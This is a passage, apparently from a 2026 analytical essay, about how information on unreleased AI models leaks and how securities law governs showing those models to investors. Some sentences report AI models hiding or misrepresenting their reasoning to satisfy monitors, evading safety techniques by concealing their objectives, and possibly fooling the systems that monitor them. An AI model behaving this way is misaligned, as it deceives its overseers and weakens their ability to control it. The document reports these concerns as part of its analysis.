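Outsiders can't settle this dispute. The three had an interest in denying misconduct, and OpenAI had an interest in presenting the dismissals as ordinary discipline. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI objected to how its staff shared information with a recipient it had approved. The case is therefore not a confirmed leak, and the dismissals don't show who the source of the Astra article was.

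The dismissals could still change what leaks. Outside evaluators need some of the details that a developer most wants to protect, and the letter warned that OpenAI might use the case to justify giving them less access. Employees who don't know the limits will probably tell evaluators less. Unclear limits do less to deter someone who contacts a reporter anonymously, because that person has already decided to break the rules.

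OpenAI found a hidden recorder in one of its San Francisco offices on or around 30 September, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it to record conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If the charge is true, an insider was trying to take secrets that no investor's NDA covered.

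Employees kept talking to the press after the dismissals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors.

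Two dozen sources are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as the number suggests if many of them were repeating the same internal discussions. The companies didn't deny the main point. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Much of what the sources said about the models' abilities was already public, since an unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. The article gave competitors few technical details and told the public more about employees' fears, including a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use.

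### Filings and court exhibits

A supplier can legally reveal a developer's plans. SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Anthropic was paying it $1.25bn a month, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). The contract gave Anthropic exclusive use until May 2029 of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power.

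A competitor could use those figures to estimate Anthropic's spending and computing capacity. The price was at most about $7.80 per GPU per hour, and the annual cost of $15bn was nearly a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. At 40% of the GPUs' full speed, the site could carry out about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly 70 times the figure in Anthropic's 2023 slides. The contract doesn't show whether Anthropic would use the GPUs to train a model or to serve customers, so this is an upper limit on a 90-day training run there.

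An NDA offers little protection here, because NDAs normally allow disclosures that the law requires. SpaceX had its own duty to tell investors about a customer of this size. A developer can ask its supplier to seek permission to black out some terms, but it can't expect the supplier to hide a contract worth more than $40bn.

Smalera notes that The Wall Street Journal obtained figures that Anthropic had shared with investors in 2026. They showed revenue of $4.8bn for the first quarter and a forecast of $10.9bn for the second. Their total of $15.7bn was close to the $16.3bn that Anthropic later reported for the half-year, so the leaked forecast was fairly accurate. But the figures concerned the company's finances rather than an unreleased model, and a banker or employee could have leaked them as easily as an investor.

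Court exhibits usually appear too late to help a competitor. In October 2022, Greg Brockman planned to show Patrick Collison an early GPT-4. His message about it became public in 2026, three years after OpenAI released the model. Courts can also let companies redact sensitive passages, as Kevin Scott's 2019 email about OpenAI shows. Lawsuits have revealed much more about how developers and investors dealt with each other than about any model that was secret at the time.

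### Bets on release dates

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who knows when a developer will release a model can therefore profit without owning any company stock.

OpenAI dismissed an employee in 2026 for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, gave staff this reason, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. This is the only confirmed case in which a developer of advanced AI dismissed someone over such trades, and it isn't clear that the information concerned a model.

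The evidence of wider trading is statistical. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Thirteen of the wallets first appeared around the launch of OpenAI's browser. In another case, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

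Such patterns are easy to misread. If 2,000 people each bet at random on an event with a 5% chance of happening, about 100 of them will win, and some of their guesses will look remarkable to an analyst who looks only at the winners. Traders may also have followed public rumours. Still, new wallets with no history are a reasonable ground for suspicion, and one person can own several.

In the nearest criminal case, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with making $1.2m on Polymarket by using confidential data about what people searched for (Allyn, 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*). The case did not involve Google's AI models. It was the second known federal criminal case over lucrative prediction-market trades. There is no confirmed case of anyone trading shares on knowledge of an unreleased AI model, but venture funds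 took the risk seriously enough to want NDA terms that would protect them from claims that they had done so.

An insider who bets on a secret can also reveal it. If a contract on a release date rises from 20 cents to 60 cents overnight, anyone watching can see that somebody has become much more confident. Allyn found traders on messaging sites searching for large, unusual bets to copy. A competitor planning its own launch could follow the same prices for free.

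### Counting the sources

Of the eleven leaks in the table, four trace to investors, suppliers or material prepared for them: Gates's interview, the announcement by Microsoft's German subsidiary, Anthropic's slides and SpaceX's filing. Three more trace mainly to employees or accidents: the Mythos files, Altman's remarks about Spud and the November report. The sources of the other four (Q*, Strawberry, the GPT-5.2 bets and the Astra article) are unknown. The best guess seems to be that all four came from employees, which would bring the total for employees and accidents to seven. If they all came from investors or suppliers instead, that group would account for eight of the eleven.

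Even the firm part of the count is misleading, because it favors sources that disclosed openly, as Gates, Microsoft and SpaceX did. Employees who could lose their jobs usually ask reporters not to name them, and so would an investor who had broken an NDA. Gates is the only person in the count known to have attended a private demonstration of the model in question, and he revealed little.

Leaks that reach a competitor but not the press don't appear in public reporting. When a fund partner mentions one company's results to the founder of another, both have good reason to keep quiet, and no article is written. Such a leak could harm a developer more than a newspaper story, because the recipient learns something that other competitors don't.

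Secrets that were kept are just as hard to count, because some may never come out. GPT-4 stayed largely secret for months, and the public learned of Microsoft's 2021 deal with OpenAI only because Microsoft revealed it 22 months later. Without a total, it is unclear how often such secrets leak. Eleven leaks would be more than half of 20 secrets but less than 1% of 2,000.

### How risk grows with the number of people

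A simple model shows why developers limit the audience for a demonstration. Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has the same chance q of leaking it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18% for 10 people, 64% for 50 and over 99% for 300, roughly the number of shareholders Anthropic had in September 2026.

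The early showings of GPT-4 offer a rough check of the leak model. About 30 people attended the dinner at Gates's house, and about 40 worked with GPT-4 at Khan Academy. For 70 people, the leak model predicts a 76% chance of a leak. Whether one occurred depends on whether Gates's hint counts. Even complete secrecy would prove little about q, the chance that each person leaks, because all 70 people would stay silent at least 5% of the time if q were about 4% or lower.

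The formula also has to account for time. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking in any month, ten people who know a secret for five months create the same 64% risk of a leak as 50 people who know it for one. Demonstrating a model early is therefore riskier than demonstrating it late to the same guests.

People probably don't leak independently of one another. An argument over safety could lead many employees to contact reporters in the same month, while nobody might leak a dull project. If half of all secrets are too dull for anyone to leak, and each person has a 4% chance of leaking any of the others, the average chance per person is still 2%, but the risk of a leak among 50 people falls from 64% to 43%. Among 300 people it is only about 50%, because the dull secrets don't leak however many people know them.

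The chance of leaking also probably varies from person to person. An executive with valuable shares in the developer has more to lose from a leak than a visitor with a stake in a competitor. One recipient with a 20% chance of leaking adds about as much risk as 11 people with a 2% chance each. If a developer starts with the people it trusts most, each new group is likely to be riskier than the last. People may also become less careful as the group grows, because a source is harder to find among 300 people than among ten.

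This leak model doesn't account for accidents. If a mistake has probability a of exposing the secret, regardless of who knows it, the total risk is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)^n. With a at 5% and q at 2%, the risk is 5% if the developer shows the AI model to nobody and 22% if it shows it to ten people. The error that exposed Mythos could have happened even if no customer had used it.

### Learning that something is possible

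All these calculations treat every leak as equally harmful, but it matters whether competitors learn how to do something or only that somebody has done it. Instructions save them experiments, while news of a success can persuade them to start a project they would otherwise have rejected. If a project costs $5m and success would be worth $50m, it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 10%. A company that puts the chance at 5% will do nothing, but a rumour with no technical information in it makes the project attractive if it raises that estimate to 40%.

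A similar case in September 2026 involved the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1m prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the problems. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August and was impressed by the results so far. It set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

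Almost 100 AI agents working together solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. One group of about 10,000 agents found a proof about 88 hours after the effort began. The proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Altman said of the decision to start, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

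The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. OpenAI inferred from it that they had solved Navier–Stokes. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted them and learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force. The rumour was therefore at least partly wrong, but it had encouraged OpenAI to begin the work that led to its proof.

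According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI before it sent its model the first prompt. He also suggested that private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may have played a part. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and says that no one accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

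The similarity between the projects is weak evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which could have led them in the same direction separately. OpenAI also says it assigned different groups of agents to all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an outside force. With enough computing power to try every version, it didn't need a tip about which one to choose. Its Euler result was for a fluid without an outside force, unlike Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But most of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it worked independently.

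The facts both sides accept are enough to show why a developer might want to hide even the existence of a result. OpenAI admits that a rumour helped prompt its effort, though it had nothing to gain by saying so. Its new model was improving quickly, so it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later anyway. In that case the rumour affected only the timing, but a few weeks can decide who publishes first. An investor who has watched an unreleased model solve a famous problem could start a similar rumour in one sentence, without knowing how the model works.

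## Late 2026: Stock-market listing and models kept for internal use

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. While the company was private, a rumour about one of its unreleased models mainly helped competitors, but now it could also move the share price. Anthropic sold the shares for $83 each and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2tn, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

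A listed developer that wants to show an investor an unreleased model must either get the investor to agree to keep it secret or disclose it publicly.

A daily share price also makes some leaks easier to notice. If Anthropic's shares rose by 3% one afternoon for no apparent reason and the company announced a strong new model the next morning, regulators could ask who had been buying. They had no such clue when Anthropic's price changed only at funding rounds.

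### What Regulation FD allows

The SEC introduced Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000 because listed companies had been giving news to favoured analysts and fund managers before other investors. It covers American companies that have to file regular reports with the SEC, including those listed on a stock exchange, but not most private companies or most foreign ones. Anthropic therefore came under it in November, while OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence were still not covered.

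The rule applies when a director, an executive or an employee who regularly deals with investors reveals material nonpublic information on the company's behalf. An employee who leaks a secret against the company's wishes doesn't put the company in breach. The rule covers disclosures to market professionals, such as brokers, analysts and fund managers, and to shareholders who are reasonably likely to trade on what they hear.

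| Who sees the unreleased model | Does Regulation FD restrict the showing? |
|---|---|
| A fund manager who has not agreed to secrecy | Yes. The developer must inform the public at the same time |
| A fund manager under an NDA | No, but insider-trading law limits what the fund may then buy and sell |
| The developer's own lawyers, accountants and bankers | No, because they already owe the developer a duty of confidence |
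| A supplier or customer that owns no shares | Generally no |
| A supplier that owns shares | Possibly, if it is likely to trade on the information and has not agreed to secrecy |
| A journalist, a government tester or an outside safety evaluator | Generally no |

If a company deliberately tells one of the restricted recipients something material, it must publish the information at the same moment, either in an SEC filing or by another method that reaches the public broadly. A planned demonstration is very unlikely to count as accidental, so this rule would apply to any material information it revealed. After an accidental disclosure, the company has 24 hours or until the next trading day begins in New York, whichever is later. That period starts when a senior official learns of the disclosure and realises that the information was material and not public. For example, if an executive lets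 slip at a fund's conference at 5pm on a Friday that a new model has finished training, and the company's top lawyer hears it, the company has until trading starts on Monday.

The exception for people who expressly agree to secrecy allows private demonstrations. The agreement can be spoken, and according to SEC staff it doesn't have to include a promise not to trade. But venture funds rarely sign NDAs before a first meeting, and a listed developer can't show them even a little of a new model without an agreement. A dinner like the one at Gates's house would also need more preparation, because if one of thirty guests managed a fund and hadn't agreed to secrecy, the developer would have to announce the model that evening.

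None of this requires a listed company to reveal that an unreleased model exists. Companies must promptly report certain events to the SEC, such as a change of chief executive, but finishing a training run is not one of them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main fraud rule's ban on misleading statements. They must show that the silence made something the company had said misleading.

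Penalties under Regulation FD are small for companies of this size. AT&T agreed in 2022 to pay $6.25m, then a record for the rule, after its staff privately gave sales figures to analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their forecasts. Investors can't sue under the rule. The embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt Anthropic more than the fine.

Before the listing, Anthropic had a last chance to show investors a model under the rules for private companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. At that stage, SEC rules let a company meet large institutional investors privately to find out whether they would buy shares, provided it tells them nothing that conflicts with the prospectus.

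### When a supplier is also a shareholder

A developer's engineers can discuss chips and data centres with an ordinary supplier without thinking about Regulation FD. Amazon and Google are harder cases because they own large stakes in Anthropic, mostly as non-voting Class N shares, which the rule does not exempt.

The difficulty is that the companies work closely together. An Anthropic engineer who talks to Amazon's chip designers every week is literally an employee who regularly communicates with a shareholder. If that engineer explains how much memory the next model needs, Anthropic may have given a shareholder material information.

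Amazon seems unlikely to trade on what a chip designer learns about an unreleased model, since the designer doesn't manage its investments. But Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with further money in $5bn steps. Nothing the designer hears can affect that decision if the contract fixes when Amazon pays and at what price, but the risk is much greater if Amazon can choose whether to invest, or negotiate the price, after learning about a model.

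Anthropic can avoid the problem by making the supplier promise to keep the information secret, as a contract for joint chip development would normally require. That promise satisfies Regulation FD, but Amazon could still commit insider trading by selling Anthropic shares while it has that information. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7bn before the listing. If it sold a tenth of them just before bad news about a model cut the share price by 10%, it would avoid a loss of about $2.4bn.

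A supplier might sell shares in a developer while some of its employees know the developer's secrets. SEC rules let it defend the sale by showing that the people who decided to sell didn't know those secrets, and that it had reasonable policies to keep the secrets from them. It can also commit to a schedule of sales before it learns any secrets. So a supplier now has its own reason to separate the engineers who work with a developer from the staff who manage its investments. This separation wouldn't necessarily keep the developer's secrets from the supplier's AI researchers, who don't trade shares for the company.

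### What a fund may trade after a demonstration

In a hypothetical example, a developer whose shares trade at $100 wants to sell $10bn of new shares privately to a fund. One of its bankers asks whether the fund will accept confidential information, without saying what the information is about. The fund signs an NDA and watches an unreleased model do a week of legal research in an hour. The developer expects the model's announcement to raise its share price by 10% and to hurt companies that sell legal software.

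The developer has complied with Regulation FD and doesn't have to tell its other shareholders yet. The fund is allowed to buy the new shares, since the seller knows everything the buyer knows. But it isn't allowed to buy existing shares on the stock market from people who haven't heard about the model. If it bought a million at $100 and sold them at $110, it would make $10m. The SEC could then ask a court to make it repay the $10m and fine it up to another $30m. A fund that considered only these sums would be deterred if it thought it had more than a 25% chance of being caught. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

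A promise of secrecy may not stop the fund from trading. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban sold his stake in the internet company Mamma.com after its chief executive told him in confidence about a planned share sale, and he avoided a loss of about $750,000. A judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009 because Cuban had agreed to keep the information secret but not to refrain from trading. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared him in 2013. A careful developer therefore writes a ban on trading into the NDA.

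The fund will want to know when the trading ban ends. An NDA for a listed company often sets a date by which the company will publish what it told the fund. That works well for a model that is about to be released. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, however, it may never want to publish, and the fund could be unable to trade for months. Many funds would rather not see the model on those terms, so a listed developer will find it hard to raise money by showing investors a model it intends to keep secret.

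The fund may also want to bet against the legal-software companies. The closest precedent is the SEC's case against Matthew Panuwat, the Medivation executive who bet on Incyte's shares. The jury found him liable in April 2024, and that September the judge denied him a new trial and fined him about $321,000, three times his profit. Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

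Panuwat's employer's policy forbade staff to use its secrets to trade other listed companies' shares, which helped the SEC show that he had breached a duty. A fund is not an employee, so its duty comes mainly from its NDA. If the NDA lets the fund use what it saw only to evaluate the investment, then using it to bet against a software company breaks the agreement, and the SEC could make the argument it made against Panuwat. If the NDA includes the clause that NVCA added in 2025, the fund owes the developer no duty to avoid such trades, and that argument is much weaker.

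The information must also be material to the company whose shares the fund trades. Incyte's shares rose about 8% when Pfizer's purchase of Medivation became public. A model that does legal research could easily matter that much to a business that sells only legal software, but it would be harder to prove that the model mattered to a chipmaker with hundreds of customers.

### What Anthropic told every investor

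Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it three times before the listing. If a prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something important, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Congress gave listed companies some protection for their forecasts, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be careful in describing models it had not yet built.

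Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 to risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Models that misbehaved during this work could undermine it, weaken the company's systems or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they were aligned.

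Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's prospectus was. Nolan called it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures by any company trying to list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. He identified "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and noted the company's warning that it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this. An investor who read the prospectus closely could learn that Anthropic's future depended on models doing its research, but not how good those models already were.

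The amendments came closer to answering that question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later Anthropic wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

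The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Zinner also noted an apparent contradiction between the filing and a report Anthropic had published the day before, on 9 November, about Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In that report, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

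Anthropic may have changed the wording for legal reasons, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. The new sentence is still weak evidence of what Anthropic had built, because it names no model, test or date, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Anthropic also writes the policy that contains the threshold, and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

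Investors couldn't easily tell whether this was good news. Faster research could make the company more valuable, but meeting the threshold also brings extra safety rules, which could delay products. In the same filing, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. It eventually sold the shares at $83, but buyers could have paid more because of its revenue, the safety statement or general excitement about AI.

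### What METR saw and could not publish

The evaluator METR had seen much more than the people buying the shares. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive non-public data from Anthropic, including a private version of the company's August risk report. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

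Its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press account in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

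METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both reviews appeared on 5 November, between the two amendments. They may have influenced the stronger wording of 10 November, though Anthropic might have adopted it anyway.

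The redactions show how listing brings back the difficulty that Bhattacharya and Ritter described, because a company selling shares to the public can't ask every buyer to sign an NDA. Anthropic instead gave the evidence to an evaluator with no financial stake in the deal, which published its conclusion.

An outside review like METR's is a promising way to establish a claim without publishing the proof, but it has limits. METR assessed risk, not the value of the shares. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers also have to trust that the redactions protect Anthropic's methods rather than just spare it embarrassment, though METR's right to say when its findings depended on redacted material gives them some reassurance.

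If the pace really has doubled, outsiders who judge Anthropic by its released models will be further behind than they used to be. When Anthropic uses a model internally for six months before release, it would make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. An investor who saw that model privately six months before its release would have a larger advantage than one who saw a model equally far ahead of release in 2025.

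### OpenAI stays private

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that he expected the company to list within a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* (2026). In September he ruled out listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and saying that OpenAI had much to do on safety and on working with governments, Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

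Altman reportedly also thinks that rapid self-improvement by AI would be a reason to stay private. Disclosure rules partly support this view. If models began to improve one another quickly, OpenAI might learn something material every week. As a listed company, it would have to watch what it told shareholders and update its public statements whenever events made them misleading. Its share price might also swing sharply with each rumour, and shareholders could sue if they thought it had hidden a setback.

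As a private company, OpenAI can show its newest model to a sovereign wealth fund without telling anyone else, because Regulation FD does not apply to it, though the fraud laws do. This suits OpenAI and the investors it invites, but the public gets less information about a company whose models may be changing very fast. Altman's explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because a listing would have forced the company to publish audited accounts and detailed risk factors when outsiders most wanted to read them.

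An American private company with more than $10m in assets generally has to register its shares and file public reports once 2,000 people hold them, not counting many employees who received theirs as pay. Regulation FD then applies even if the shares never trade on an exchange. Special-purpose vehicles help companies stay below that threshold, because a vehicle with many investors usually counts as a single holder.

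### Reasons to keep a model internal

Developers have usually treated an unreleased model as an unfinished product. By late 2026, some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Mills, relying on leaks from employees, reported that others were debating whether to train new models at all.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen already expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced programming or research abilities for themselves. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected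 public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

The most common reason for withholding models, raised in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise take $1m in AI researchers' salaries. If that guess is right, and the research is worth what the researchers are paid, a developer that could sell the same computing to customers for $200,000 would gain five times as much by using the model for its own research. Six interviewees raised security concerns, including the risk that competitors would train their own models on a released model's answers.

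The need for money gives developers a reason not to keep models secret, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that secrecy is less likely than people think because developers have to raise another $20bn every year and show investors growing revenue. Others thought governments would intervene if a company kept such a model to itself, or that employees would leak or boast about it.

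The study is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Only seven interviewees worked at a leading AI company at the time. The interviews took place before Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026.

The financial argument has since become more complicated. Anthropic had $131bn on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and raised another $81.3bn from it, so it could survive a delay to one model. But Rijo reports that it has committed to spend about $895bn, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Its cash and the money from the listing would cover less than a quarter of that, so it has to keep selling something. Shareholders will also now examine its revenue every three months.

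Those shareholders have little power to make Anthropic release a particular model. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company controls 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It could defend withholding a profitable model more easily than most listed companies could, but falling revenue would still make it harder to pay for the next one.

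A compromise is to keep the strongest model for internal use and sell weaker ones trained on its output. One of Field's interviewees expected this because the large model would be too expensive to offer and selling it would help competitors copy it. Mills describes another version, in which companies let customers benefit from their best models through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the models themselves.

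Either arrangement would make private demonstrations more important. Investors have been able to judge a developer partly by using its public models, which usually reflected what the company could build some months earlier. If the company never releases its best model, customers can test only what it chooses to sell, and a private demonstration becomes one of the few ways to find out what it has built.

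Keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why an internal model can be more dangerous than a public one in some respects. Companies often use internal versions that will comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Outsiders also see no evidence of how a model behaves when only the company's staff use it, whereas a public product prompts user complaints and tests by independent researchers. Unreleased models that no customer was using were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

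### Proposals for public disclosure

California and New York already require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, but Kwon and Casper found that the reports are confidential summaries that nobody independently checks. Neither law defines "extensively", a word that helps determine what the law covers. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would allow enforcement action only when a company released a system to outsiders. The EU's rules appear to cover some internal use, but they require detailed reports on a model only when it reaches the market.

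Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer a set list of questions about the models they use for AI research and other sensitive internal work. Besides test scores, developers would disclose:

- how much of their internal computing these models use, compared with the models that the public can buy
- how long the models work without human direction, from seconds to days
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
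- roughly how many employees have access, and which uses the company forbids
- how the company has tested its safeguards, including whether a model can fool the systems that monitor it

Developers object that the answers would give away trade secrets. A competitor could learn where in the training process a company uses AI, or discover a use it had never thought of. Charnock and colleagues reply that a public summary could list general uses, such as writing code and generating training data, while auditors and regulators received the details. They note that Anthropic has already reported an average fourfold increase in staff productivity from its Mythos preview without revealing how the staff used it.

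The other main objection is that disclosure could speed up the race between developers. If a company reported that its own research now took 40% of the computing it used to run models, up from 10% a quarter earlier, its competitors would probably conclude that the research was succeeding. They might then move their own computing away from customers to keep up. Something similar happened when OpenAI heard a rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem, but a company's report would be official and more reliable.

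Charnock and colleagues would let developers summarise such figures or report them confidentially, as with other sensitive figures. This reduces the danger of a race, but the public would also learn much less. They would also let developers delay publishing details of how internal models relate to released ones. A delay helps less when development is fast, because competitors may already have guessed the news and outsiders learn about a model after the company has replaced it.

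Ordinary investors also learn nothing from confidential reporting. A regulator may know that a company's best model has begun to run most of its experiments while the people trading its shares do not. Government testers who examine a system early may also know things that those investors don't. Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American officials attack non-public versions of their safeguards, and the officials found weaknesses that the companies could fix. Those previews differ from a demonstration for a fund because the government isn't deciding whether to buy shares.

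A public summary of how capable a listed developer's internal models are, and how much the developer relies on them, has an advantage that Charnock and colleagues don't discuss. A fund manager who later sees one of those models in private learns less nonpublic information. The developer would then have less to protect under Regulation FD, and the fund could return to trading sooner.
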